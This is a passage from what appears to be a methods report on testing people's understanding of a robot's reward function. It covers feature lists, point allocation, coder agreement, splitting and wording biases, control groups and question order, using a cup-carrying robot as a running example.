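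The cup robot shows how large the error could be. A participant who knows the weights exactly but sees a list of height, path, person and "other" should give "other" the laptop's 53 points. If she moves only 16% to 28% of them, as the students did, "other" gets between 9 and 15 points and height gets about 50, which is close to the laptop's true weight. This estimate is rough, because the students were using general knowledge to estimate how often cars fail, and someone who has just watched a robot swerve around a laptop may find it harder to forget the laptop.

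### Using an "other" option

An "other" option is still worth including. A participant who gives it 20 points very likely believes the reward depends on something that isn't on the list, but one who gives it none may still hold such a belief that didn't come to mind when she answered.

A blank line probably works better than an "all other" category. The researcher can ask, "Is there anything else the robot cares about? Write it down before you divide the points," and then let participants give points to whatever they wrote. In the fault-tree study, the three causes missing from the first shortened tree got 39 points from people who saw them named, and at most 6 from people who could only put them under "all other". A participant who writes down "speed" is likewise giving points to a named feature. Some people will make something up to fill the line, so the question should also offer "nothing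 else".

When the list contains all the robot's features, the correct number of points for "other" is zero. The researcher should still count the points people give to "other" when scoring. If she drops them and rescales the rest to 100, the participant who believes half the reward is speed will again get an almost perfect score.

### Asking an open question first

Sanneman and Shah's free-response assessment does not use a list. Coders turn people's written answers into features and pairwise orderings, and the score uses the same formula as feature sub-selection.

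For example, a participant writes, "Mainly it avoids the laptop. It also keeps the cup low and doesn't go too far out of its way." A coder records laptop, height and path, with the laptop above each of the other two. She doesn't say whether height matters more than path, so her answer has five items, all correct, and scores 5/10 = 0.50. If she had ranked these three features on a list and put height above path, she would have scored 0.60. Free-response scores tend to be lower for the same knowledge because people don't mention everything they believe or compare everything they mention. Sanneman notes that even experts often find it difficult or impossible to list their own objectives completely, and listing a robot's is unlikely to be easier. An omission in a free response is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't know about a feature.

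Vague answers are harder to code. Suppose someone writes, "It stays away from things that could break or get hurt." One coder records laptop and person, for a score of 0.20. Another thinks "things" refers only to objects and records just the laptop, for 0.10. An answer like "it's careful" contains no feature. Coders also need a rule for whether the order in which people mention features counts as a ranking. If "it avoids the laptop and keeps the cup low" counts as putting the laptop first, it scores 0.30; otherwise it scores 0.20. The researcher should settle these rules on practice answers before the coders see the real ones. An interviewer can also follow up "it's careful" with "What does it do to be careful?" to get more detail without naming a feature.

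At least two people should code the answers independently, and the researcher should check their agreement one feature at a time. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 30 answers mentions the person. One says yes to three answers, the other to two, and only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 27 of 30, or 90%, but mostly because both say no almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

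kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.067 + 0.9 × 0.933 = 0.847, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.847)/(1 − 0.847) = 0.35, which is poor. Overall agreement can look good because the laptop is easy to spot, even when the coders disagree about the features that few people mention.

The open question has to come before the list. Otherwise, someone who has read "keeping the cup low" on the list can repeat it as her own idea, and the coder won't be able to tell. Answering the open question first gives participants no new information about the robot, although it may make them reluctant to change their minds when they see the list. If the study measures understanding before and after people watch the robot, a list shown in the first round also biases answers to the open question in the second. One solution is to show the list only at the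 end of the study.

Sanneman and Shah combine the free-response and sub-selection scores with equal weight into one score for feature space. It's better to report them separately as well, because the difference is informative. A participant who names only the laptop scores 0.10. If she then picks laptop, height and path from the list, she scores 0.60. She may have recognised features she had noticed but not mentioned, or she may have picked ones that sounded sensible for a robot with a cup. A baseline group that never saw the robot can help distinguish these two explanations.

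Free responses also help to write the list. If several people in a pilot study wrongly say that the robot avoids sudden movements, "moving smoothly" is a good distractor, because it is a mistake people actually make.

### When the person and the robot don't share features

All of this assumes that a feature's name means the same thing to the person and the robot. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) starts from the possibility that it doesn't. People and robots each build a representation of the task, which is the information they take from what they see and use to make decisions. A person might care whether the robot carries coffee "around" her laptop, but what counts as "around" differs between people and situations. Bobu thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to list every feature that could matter to people.

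A robot that lacks a feature a person cares about misreads that person. In one of Bobu's examples, a user pushes a robot arm away because it has come too close to her. The robot has no feature for personal space, so it may take the push as a correction to something it does have a feature for, such as the angle of the mug, and spill the coffee. Bobu's work aims to make the robot's representation more like the person's. In a test of understanding, by contrast, the robot's features are the correct answer, however strange, and the test measures whether the person has identified them.

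A supplied list can completely hide a mismatch between what a participant means by a feature and what the robot measures. Merker and colleagues' robot measured distance to the laptop only horizontally, so a cup one metre directly above the laptop counted as zero distance from it. If the cup robot measures distance the same way, a participant can tick "staying away from the laptop", rank it first, give it 53 points and still expect the robot to get away from the laptop by lifting the cup above it. She gets a perfect score because the scoring compares only the labels.

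One way to find out is to ask about similarity. Bobu had people judge whether robot behaviours were similar, on the theory that people who find two behaviours alike must represent them alike. She reports that robots learned representations much closer to people's from these judgements than with earlier methods. For the cup robot, the researcher can show participants three positions of the cup (20 centimetres above the laptop, one metre above it, and one metre to the side) and ask, "As far as the laptop is concerned, which two are the same to the robot?" If the robot measures horizontal distance, the correct answer is the two positions above the laptop. A participant who thinks in straight-line distance will choose the two that are one metre away.

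People's predictions can also reveal a feature that isn't on the list. Bobu's robots estimate how well their own features explain what a person does, and treat behaviour they can't explain as a sign that a feature is missing. A researcher can do the same with a participant's predictions. The cup robot's detour has feature values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose the participant predicts that the robot will instead take a route with values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which is worse on all four. No set of penalties on the listed features would make that route better, so either she made a slip or she has something else in mind. If she keeps making predictions like this, the researcher should ask her what else she is considering.

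Sometimes the robot's features have no names because a neural network learned them from data. Sanneman and Shah say that explaining such a reward through its features may be infeasible, and suggest using concepts that people understand instead. They planned to define the concepts in advance and find their weights by regression, which chooses the weights that best reproduce the robot's reward. These weights serve as an answer key, but its accuracy depends on how well they fit the reward. If four concepts account for 60% of the variation in the robot's reward, someone who gets all the weights right still knows nothing about the other 40%, so the researcher should report the quality of the fit next to the participants' scores.

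## Naming, splitting and merging the listed features

Two researchers can agree on which features to list but divide them differently. One lists "the laptop", and the other lists "the laptop's screen" and "the laptop's keyboard" separately. A person may answer the two lists differently even if their belief about the robot stays the same.

### Splitting a feature

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the attributes of three objectives, which were described by three, four, five or six attributes depending on the participant. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several ways of asking, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

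Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people also divide probability too evenly among whichever events the researcher lists. Dividing 100 points among features is a similar task because the total is fixed in both.

Even the wording of a question can suggest how many categories there are. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, describes Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 experiments on this. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so a person with no information might say 1/2. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, so she might say 1/7. Among 94 people who answered questions like these, 49% of those given the second kind of wording answered with the equal share for the longer list (here 1/7), compared with 19% of those given the first.

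The effect remained when people had some evidence. After reading part of a recommendation letter, participants estimated a job candidate's chances at a median of 0.40 with the first wording and 0.23 with the second. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the experiments with 603 people. Most of the effects reappeared but were weaker, and one question and a betting experiment gave no consistent support.

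The cup robot shows what this could do to a weight question. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgement as a mixture of what the person knows and equal shares. For feature weights, the model would be

answer = a × true share + (1 − a) × (lines for this feature / lines on the list)

Assume that a participant knows the weights exactly and that a is 0.5, so her answers fall halfway between the true shares and equal shares. The value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple and doesn't come from an experiment. If a feature takes up two lines, the table gives the sum of both:

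| Feature | Correct points | Four lines | Laptop split in two | Person split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 53 | 39 | 47 | 37 |
| Height | 27 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| Path | 13 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Person | 7 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Points out of place | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

The laptop gets 39 points on the four-line list and 47 after the split, although the participant's belief hasn't changed. She also seems better informed, because the laptop really does have the largest weight and the split raises the share it would get if points were divided equally among the lines. If the researcher instead splits the person into "the person's face" and "the person's hands", the participant looks less informed, and closeness to the person moves from last place to a tie with cup height.

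Splitting also causes trouble for rankings. If the screen and the keyboard each account for half of the laptop's weight, each has 27 points, the same as cup height, so all three tie for first. If the laptop were split into three equal parts, cup height would come first. If the robot measures only its closeness to the laptop as a whole, the reward doesn't determine how to divide the 53 points between the parts. The researcher can then score only their total, so it's best not to use split features in a ranking question.

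### Why the weights change

Weber and colleagues think that describing an attribute in more detail makes it stand out and come to mind more easily. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* applies this idea to weights. Employees of an electric utility weighed the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system, once with all the attributes together and once group by group. Their answers were consistent with starting from equal shares within each group.

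Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, objects that researchers drew conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. In one example, people weighed two objectives, one made up of two attributes and the other of four. On average, the second objective got about half of the weight when people weighed the objectives directly, and 64% when the researchers added up the weights of its four attributes. But one of these people gave it 77% directly and 79% through its attributes, so the split hardly affected that person's answer. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, add that averages tend towards even weights.

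In a later experiment by Pöyhönen and two colleagues (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*), splitting a feature raised its weight in some cases and lowered it in others. The idea that people start from equal shares can't explain the lower weights, since listing a feature on two lines always increases its equal share. The researchers' explanation is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the features, and scaling the numbers to a fixed total then distorts them.

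Suppose a participant knows only the order of the cup robot's features and gives them evenly spaced weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10. After the laptop is split into screen and keyboard, there are five features, and the evenly spaced weights would be 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The screen, the keyboard and cup height tie for first place, so she gives each the average of the top three weights, 40. Scaled to 100, her answer is 53 for the laptop, 27 for height, 13 for path and 7 for the person. All four are exactly right, even though she knows only the order of the features.

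Suppose a robot has more even weights: 1.5 for the laptop, 1.2 for height, 1 for path and 0.5 for the person. The laptop's true share is 36 points out of 100, and a participant who uses evenly spaced numbers gives it 40. After the split, the screen and the keyboard each have a weight of 0.75 and rank below height and path. She now gives 50 to height, 40 to path, 25 to each part of the laptop and 10 to the person. The laptop gets 50 of these 150 points, so its share falls to 33 out of 100. For a participant who is pulled halfway towards equal shares, the laptop's share would instead rise from 30 to 38. Because the two shares move in opposite directions, a researcher could use a robot like this one to find out which explanation is right.

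### Grouping features under headings

Headings can affect the answers even if the features stay the same. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way people group options influences how they divide money among beneficiaries and what they choose from a menu. The effect was weaker for people with more relevant experience and for those with stronger preferences. Attempts to repeat one of the original experiments, in which people chose sweets from bowls that grouped the kinds in different ways, had mixed results. According to Ding and Feldman, one team found no effect, while another, which included Feldman, found one.

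Suppose the researcher puts the laptop under "Equipment" and the other three features under "Everything else", and participants first divide the points between the headings. The correct split is 53 to 47. A participant whose answer falls halfway between the correct split and equal shares would give "Equipment", and therefore the laptop, 52 points instead of the 39 it got on the plain list. This is nearly correct, but only because the heaviest feature has a heading to itself. The simplest solution is to leave out the headings.

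### Merging features into broader concepts

Researchers can replace features that have no names with broader concepts, and Sanneman and Shah also suggest combining features when there are too many for a person to keep in mind. But the robot's reward has no weights for these new concepts, so the researchers have to construct the answer key.

The simplest answer key adds up the weights. If "closeness to obstacles" combines the laptop and the person, its weight is −4.5, and the correct division of points is 60 for obstacles, 27 for height and 13 for path. This is right if the question is about all the merged features changing together, as in "Suppose the robot moves from as close as possible to both obstacles to as far as possible from both. How much is that worth to it?"

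But many routes bring the robot closer to one obstacle and farther from the other. On the straight route, closeness is 0.8 for the laptop and 0.1 for the person, and on the detour it is 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.45 on both. Cup height is the same too, so someone who thinks in terms of "obstacles" will expect the robot to take the straight route because it is shorter, but the robot takes the detour. They could give the merged features exactly 60, 27 and 13 points and still predict the wrong route.

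The merged feature would reproduce the reward exactly if it counted the laptop eight times as much as the person, as the robot's weights do. But a participant who reads only the word "obstacles" can't know this ratio, which is the most important fact about the robot.

Concept weights found by regression also depend on the routes the researcher uses. If the person always sits right beside the laptop, the robot's closeness to one rises and falls with its closeness to the other, so the average of the two describes both well, but it describes neither well if they sit on opposite sides of the table. The routes used for the regression should therefore resemble the ones that participants watch or predict.

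To check a ranking, a researcher can divide the routes into several sets, repeat the regression on each, and see whether the concepts keep the same order. If "obstacles" always comes first but height and path change places between sets, only the two comparisons with "obstacles" have reliable answers, and the score should leave out the comparison between height and path. It's also a bad idea to merge features whose weights have opposite signs. If a robot's reward increased near the person and decreased near the laptop, the two weights could nearly cancel out, making it look as if obstacles hardly affected the reward.

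Broader names also suggest things the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the researcher merges the laptop, cup height and the person into "being careful", which makes up 87 of the 100 points. A participant who gives it 87 gets a perfect score, but she may expect the robot to slow down near the edge of the table and keep the cup upright, even though its reward includes neither speed nor tilt.

### What a name refers to when the reward is a neural network

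In a linear reward, "closeness to the laptop" refers to a number that the robot computes. A neural network may produce a reward from a camera image without computing that number. The name then refers to something the researcher measures outside the network, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop in each image. Saying that the robot "cares about the laptop" means that the reward tends to change when this distance changes.

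Such a statement can be true in some situations and false in others. Suppose the laptop was near the edge of the table in every training image, and the network learned to give low rewards near the edge. A regression over similar images would give closeness to the laptop a large weight. If the researcher moves the laptop to the middle of the table and the reward stays the same, the network was responding to the edge. So she should check the answer key by changing one thing at a time, as well as by regression.

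A concept's effect may also vary with its level. A network might strongly penalise the cup for being within 20 centimetres of the laptop and not penalise it at all beyond that. No single number of points describes this, but a question such as "How close can the cup get to the laptop before the robot is penalised?" has a definite answer.

### Names that suggest an answer

The cup robot's fourth feature, which deserves 7 points, could be called "safety" or "distance to the person". Many people would rank safety first for any robot because they think robots should be safe. They may also count the laptop and the height of the cup as part of safety. If they do, 87 points would be a reasonable answer, but the researcher would mark it wrong.

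*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, reviews research describing similar problems in training AI systems with human feedback. It cites evidence that people who rate text as helpful, harmless or honest have considerable freedom to interpret these words, and that their judgements often differ. It also cites studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it desirable norms. A person who has just taught a robot might do the same with a word like "safety" and report what the robot should value.

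Subtler differences in wording can matter too. "Taking shortcuts" and "keeping the path short" describe the same behaviour, but the first sounds like a fault. The researcher can avoid such hints by naming what the robot measures and defining it, for example "Path length: how far the cup travels from start to finish."

The names should also all point in the same direction. A weight of −4 on closeness to the laptop is the same as a weight of +4 on distance from it, if distance is 1 minus closeness. If the list mixes "closeness to the laptop" with "distance from the person", a participant who knows the robot avoids both has to move one slider down and the other up. Some people will move both the same way by mistake, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that they misunderstood the robot.

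### An experiment that changed only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested how much wording matters. Participants learned about a simulated delivery van that earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It pays for every move and can pick up coins on the way. They then compared pairs of short paths, 50 pairs each, and chose one from each pair. Three groups of nine people saw different questions:

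- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The path that earns more points right away may not reflect the better decisions. For example, a path may pick up a coin but move away from the destination, when heading straight there is the better decision. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the path with the higher immediate total and how often it chose the one that reflected the better decisions. In another experiment, with ten people per group, they taught participants to apply one of these two standards, using practice, feedback and a question that named the standard.

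| Change | Choices that match the immediate total | Choices that match the better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Different question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training, practice and a matching question | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the group with the neutral question and the second is for the group steered towards that standard. Asking about immediate outcomes changed the answers significantly (p = 0.016), but asking about decision-making did not (p = 0.71). People who got the neutral question already tended to judge by the quality of the decisions, so there was less room for the decision-making question to change the answers.

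The p-values come from a test that treats each choice as independent, but only nine people made all the choices in each group, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the result a lot. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 recruits for the wording experiment because they did badly on a comprehension survey or failed an attention check. And participants chose the path they thought was better, instead of saying what a robot values.

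Still, they all knew the van's rewards before they answered, so the experiment shows that people with the same information can give different answers because of small differences in wording. The same could happen with "matters most to the robot" and "affects the robot's choices most". The larger effect of training suggests that explaining a question and letting people practise will help more than searching for the perfect wording.

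The effect of a new wording is also hard to predict. The researchers proposed several candidate questions and voted on them. In a second version of the task, where tunnels took the van to a random place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by how things turned out, including luck. Answers didn't move significantly in that direction, but they did move significantly towards judging the decisions.

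### The order of the list

This report lists the cup robot's features from most heavily weighted to least. Using that order in a study would give the answer away. If participants rank the features by dragging them into order, anyone who leaves the list untouched gets a perfect score. On the weight question, people who write descending numbers down the page would also look better informed than they are.

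Each participant should see the features in a new random order, and the researcher should record it. If she shuffles the list only once, whichever feature ends up at the top may still get more points from everyone. With four features, she can use four orders in which each feature appears once in each position, instead of random orders. If the feature at the top gets 35 points on average, whichever feature it is, and the one at the bottom gets 15, position is affecting the answers.

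### Three checks before the main study

To check for splitting effects, the researcher can give half of the pilot participants the four-line list and the other half a list with the laptop split into two lines, then compare the total points for the laptop. Equal shares would give the laptop 25 points on the first list and 40 on the second, a difference of 15. If the actual difference is 7.5, equal shares have a weight of about half in people's answers. In that case, the 39 points on the four-line list correspond to a belief of (39 − 0.5 × 25)/0.5 = 53 points.

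If the difference between lists doesn't come from a pull toward equal shares, this correction can be badly wrong. Participants who used evenly spaced numbers gave the laptop 40 points on one list and 53 on the other. The correction puts their belief at 160 points out of 100, which is impossible, so they weren't starting from equal shares. The correction also applies only to group averages. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the pilot needs about 64 participants per list to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference.

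Pöyhönen suggests running the check with individuals as well. The person weighs the attributes, answers extra questions in which one of them is split, and explains any inconsistency. For the cup robot, the researcher could say, "You gave the laptop 39 points here, but the screen and keyboard 47 together. Which is closer to what you think?" Pöyhönen also tested whether people give more consistent weights after learning about the method. The results were encouraging, but the groups were small. She warns that the biases are likely when people fill in a questionnaire and nobody discusses the answers with them.

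To check whether list order affects the answers, the researcher can compare the average points for each position in the shuffled pilot lists. If the averages differ a lot, it may help to show the features in a circle or ask about them one at a time.

To check the names, a researcher can ask a few people who won't take part in the main study, "What would the robot do differently if it cared more about this?" For "path length", an answer like "It would take the shortest way" is fine. If several people answer for "closeness to the person" that the robot would move more slowly near people, the definition should say that speed doesn't count.

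The researcher can also show people pairs of routes and ask which one has more of the named feature, without mentioning the reward. If people agree with the robot's measurement on the pairs where the difference is large, the name works. If half of them say the straight route is closer to "obstacles" and the other half choose the detour, she should split the feature back into the laptop and the person.

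## Running the questions in a study without giving the answers away

Researchers often explain a robot's reward to people and then ask them what the reward is, to find out which kind of explanation works best. If the explanation shows the features by name with their weights, and the question uses the same names, participants can copy the answer. Suppose people see a bar chart of the cup robot's reward, with 53 for the laptop, 27 for height, 13 for path and 7 for the person. A minute later, they rank the same four names. Anyone who remembers the chart scores 1.00, even if they don't know that the robot will take a detour to stay away from the laptop.

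How much people can copy depends on the explanation:

| Explanation of the cup robot | What participants can copy | What they have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of the four weights | The order and the points | Nothing |
| "It avoids the laptop above all, then keeps the cup low" | The top two features | The other two, and all the points |
| "It takes care not to break things" | Nothing | Which features this covers, and everything else |
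| Videos of five routes | Nothing | Everything |

People answer a direct question more easily when the explanation resembles it. If they do better on a ranking question with the bar chart than with the videos, the result shows that reading a chart is easier than inferring weights from routes, which the researcher already knew. The reward bars for the Highway and Pacman agents had the same advantage over videos.

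Copying could also explain a result that looks like strong evidence of understanding. Sanneman and colleagues found that people's ranking scores fell as the simplified pictures of the reward became less accurate. In the grid-navigation task, the picture was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. Scores would fall in this way if people understood the reward, but also if they just read the order off the colours, because their answers could only be as good as the map. The experiment was meant to test whether a map's accuracy predicts what people take from it, so copying isn't a problem for that purpose, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether people could use what they had read.

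### Direct information, abstractions and the number of features

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), by Sanneman and Shah, compares a broad range of explanations. They sorted the explanations by the type of information they give, varied the number of features in the reward, and tested understanding in several ways. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features under broader concepts, supported understanding better than every other approach except direct information. With complex rewards, they also came with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. When the reward had more features, participants had a higher workload and understood less.

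Copying could inflate the result for direct information more easily than any other result. The tests that Sanneman and Shah had proposed a year earlier include both feature-space and policy-space questions. People can answer only the feature-space questions by repeating the explanation, so an advantage on the policy-space questions would be much better evidence that direct information helps.

The result for abstractions is harder to explain by copying, as long as the test lists the original features. Someone who has read that the cup robot "protects equipment" still has to work out that "equipment" means the laptop.

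Understanding scores could drop with more features partly because participants have more to remember. Suppose a participant remembers the three tallest bars of a chart and guesses the rest. With four features, she gets a perfect feature ranking score, because only one place is left to fill. With eight features, she averages 0.70, even though she understands the robot just as well.

Sanneman's thesis describes a series of such experiments, some of which also varied how many tasks people had to do at once. They suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user.

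### A group that gets no explanation

The most basic remedy is a baseline group that answers the same questions, with the same feature list, but gets no explanation. Suppose this group averages 0.55 on the ranking question and the group with the bar chart averages 0.85. The chart added 0.30. Comparing the chart group with random ranking, which would average 0.37, would overstate the gain as 0.48.

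*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* shows why a control group matters. Its 124 participants watched a software agent play a simple strategy game. The control group saw no explanations, and the other three groups saw saliency maps (which highlight what the agent attends to), reward decomposition bars, or both. Only the group that saw both scored significantly better than the control group. With about 31 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit of the bars alone, but without the control group nobody could have known that this benefit was in doubt.

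People who get an explanation also spend more time thinking about the robot, which could improve their answers whatever the explanation contains. A second control can rule this out by giving people an explanation that looks like the real one but conveys little about the reward. Sanneman and colleagues did this by drawing some of their heat maps with squares grouped by horizontal position instead of reward, keeping the same number of regions. For the cup robot, the equivalent could be a bar chart of how long the robot spends over each part of the table.

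If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a study needs about 44 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, so each control group adds about 44 people. A control group also doesn't stop anyone from copying. It shows how much of a score people could have got without the explanation, but not whether the rest comes from understanding or memory.

### A delay before the questions

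A delay between the explanation and the questions gives people time to forget the explanation's wording. It can last ten minutes, filled with videos of another robot, or a day or more, as in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*.

Waiting a day before asking the questions is a weak defence against copying, because most people can remember four names in order that long if they try. Online participants can also take a screenshot of the chart, and a bonus for good answers gives them a reason to. Sanneman and colleagues paid online participants $7 or $10 and gave the best performers another $20. People who understood the reward also forget, so a lower score after a day doesn't show that the first score came from copying.

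A delay is better for testing whether knowledge lasts, which matters if the robot explains itself once and people then work with it for weeks. If the chart stays on a screen beside the robot, a test that takes it away is harder than the real situation.

The main drawback is that some participants don't come back. If 30 out of 100 drop out, the remaining 70 may be more motivated than those who left, and if more people drop out of one group than another, the comparison is no longer fair. The group without an explanation also has to wait, so it loses people too.

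### New names at the test

The question can be worded differently from the explanation, for example "leaving room around the computer" instead of "staying away from the laptop". This catches only people who memorised the words without thinking about their meaning, and there are probably few of them. Pictures are a stronger test because participants have to know what each feature named in the explanation looks like on a table. Each item can show two images that differ in one feature, such as the cup close to the laptop and the cup far from it, and participants rank the changes by how much they matter to the robot.

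Participants may misread a new name or picture. For example, a cup held higher above the table also looks farther from the laptop, so a person who knows the reward perfectly could still misread the picture meant to show cup height. At the end of the study, the researcher can ask participants to match the old names to the new items. If many get this wrong, the new items are unclear.

To measure how much the names contribute, half of each group can get the old names and half the new ones. Suppose the bar-chart group scores 0.90 with the old names and 0.65 with the new ones, while the group without an explanation scores 0.50 with both. The chart's lead shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15, so more than half of it depended on seeing the same words again. With 44 people in each of the four resulting groups, the study needs 176 people.

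### A question that goes beyond the explanation

A transfer question asks for something that follows from the explanation but isn't in it. For the cup robot, the researcher can ask about trade-offs. Suppose path length runs from 1 to 3 metres as before, and closeness to the laptop runs from 0 at 50 centimetres or more to 1 at the laptop itself. The researcher tells participants these ranges and asks two questions:

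- "The robot can pass the laptop at 25 centimetres, or go 0.6 metres further and pass it at 30. Which will it do?"
- "What if it has to go 1.2 metres further?"

Passing at 30 centimetres instead of 25 lowers closeness by 0.1, which raises the robot's reward by 0.4. An extra 0.6 metres of travel lowers the reward by 0.3, so the robot takes the longer route. An extra 1.2 metres lowers it by 0.6, so the robot takes the shorter one. Someone who has copied only the order of the features knows that the laptop comes first and will expect the longer route both times.

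These questions need no extra groups and take a minute or two, so they require the least effort of the four remedies. But they require arithmetic or a good feel for quantities, so someone who knows the weights may still get them wrong. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence than a right one, and even a right answer proves little alone, because a quarter of people who guess on both questions will get both right. Answering the questions also involves predicting what the robot will do, so a researcher who wants to distinguish knowledge of the reward from prediction should report the results separately.

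### The order of the questions

A study that uses several kinds of question should start with the open question, which gives nothing away, then move to the prediction task and leave the feature list until last. The prediction task gives some hints, because participants will suspect that the laptop matters if it is in a different place in every scene. The list reveals the most, because it names every feature. A participant who had forgotten about cup height will remember it when she reads "keeping the cup low", and if she makes her predictions afterwards, they will be better than they would have been without the list.

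The order of the questions also matters. Participants should first tick the features that matter, then rank them, then divide the points. The multiple-choice question should come last because every option shows a complete set of weights, which people could reuse when they divide their points. Participants shouldn't be able to change earlier answers, and they should find out whether their predictions were right only at the end.

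The features on the list should be in a different order from the explanation. If the chart runs from the tallest bar to the shortest and the list follows it, people can copy positions without reading the names. Shuffling the list prevents this, and it also prevents ordinary order effects. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) point to a large body of survey research on those effects.

When the questions are in a fixed order, participants reach the list tired but more practised at thinking about the robot's routes, and both can affect their list scores. The researcher can give a small extra group the list first. If this group predicts better than the others, the difference shows how much the list taught them.

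Practice questions can give away answers too. Before their experiment began, Sanneman and colleagues showed participants example explanations with the correct answers to both kinds of question, so that people wouldn't have to learn the format during the test. This helps, but it also tells people that a ranking question is coming, so they may read the explanation only for the order of the features. For the cup robot, the practice questions should be about a robot with different features, such as a vacuum cleaner, and every group should get them, including the group that sees no explanation.

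### Asking again and again while someone teaches

A researcher could track a teacher's beliefs over time by asking after every lesson. Human factors research has an established method of this kind, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which tests people's understanding at several points during a task. Sanneman and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to apply the technique to something as abstract as a reward function.

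Asking a teacher questions can also change what she teaches. The cup robot's teacher concentrated on the laptop and neglected the person. Suppose that after her first lesson she has to rank the four features. She reads "staying away from the person", realises she forgot about it, and keeps the cup well away from the person in her next demonstrations. The robot's weight for that feature moves from −0.5 towards the −3 she had in mind. This is good for the robot, but the researcher can no longer see what the teacher would have done without the question. If the study compares ways for a robot to show what it has learned, the researcher may credit the robot's feedback with an improvement that the ranking question partly caused.

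No published study seems to have tested this by comparing teachers who answer ranking or weight questions between lessons with teachers who don't. The closest evidence comes from one condition of Merker and colleagues' coffee-cup study, in which the robot named the feature it was unsure about and asked for a demonstration that focused on it. When it named the person, participants' average distance to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as when it gave no guidance, and how upright they kept the cup varied 1.9 times as much. People apparently paid less attention to whatever the robot hadn't mentioned.

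Naming the feature hardly changed the average distance participants kept from the person (0.418 on the study's scale, compared with 0.412 without guidance), but the distances varied much more between participants (standard deviation 0.099, compared with 0.022). The effect was similar but smaller when the robot named the laptop. Merker and colleagues think some participants took the request to mean "show me a safe working distance" and came closer, while others took it to mean "stay as far away as you can".

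So a single sentence can change how people teach, and in different directions. But the robot also told people to focus on the feature, whereas a ranking question names all the features without telling people to focus on any of them. A ranking question might make teachers think a little more about every feature, or mostly about the ones they had forgotten.

Telling people which feature to focus on can also do harm if it goes on for too long. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this while a robot learned from people's choices between two routes. In simulations where the earlier teaching had neglected one feature, the instruction sped up learning at first, but after more choices the learned reward got worse. The simulated people judged the routes only by the named feature, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others.

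To test the effect of the questions, a researcher could have two groups teach the same robot for the same time. One group answers the ranking question after every lesson and the other only at the end. If the robots end up with different weights, the questions have changed the lessons. A researcher who only wants to avoid the problem can ask each teacher only once, with different teachers asked at different points. Following beliefs across four lessons with 20 answers at each point then takes 80 teachers instead of 20. A compromise that needs fewer teachers is to ask only the open question between lessons and save the list for the end. This also reduces the chance that people remember their last answer and repeat it, which may make it look as if they have learned less than they have.

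### What two recent robot-teaching studies measured

In both studies, Merker and colleagues told people which feature the robot was uncertain about, but they didn't test what people believed about the robot's reward. They mainly measured how good a reward the robot learned from people's teaching. To do this, they used the learned reward to pick the best routes from a large set, then scored those routes with the true reward.

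This score shows whether the robot ended up with a good reward, but not whether the teacher knows what it learned. For example, the score is good if the cup robot has the right weight for the person but its teacher thinks it still ignores people. The score is bad if she thinks the robot has learned to avoid people and it hasn't, although she is equally wrong in both cases.

In the coffee-cup study, workload didn't differ significantly between conditions. When asked which method they preferred, five of the twelve participants chose the named feature, five chose watching the robot's route first, and two chose no guidance. The question that came closest to measuring people's beliefs about the robot asked which features they had emphasised in their demonstrations. The instructions told them to focus on what the robot didn't understand, so their answers indirectly show what they thought it was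 missing. But a person could name the right feature without knowing how much weight the robot gave it.

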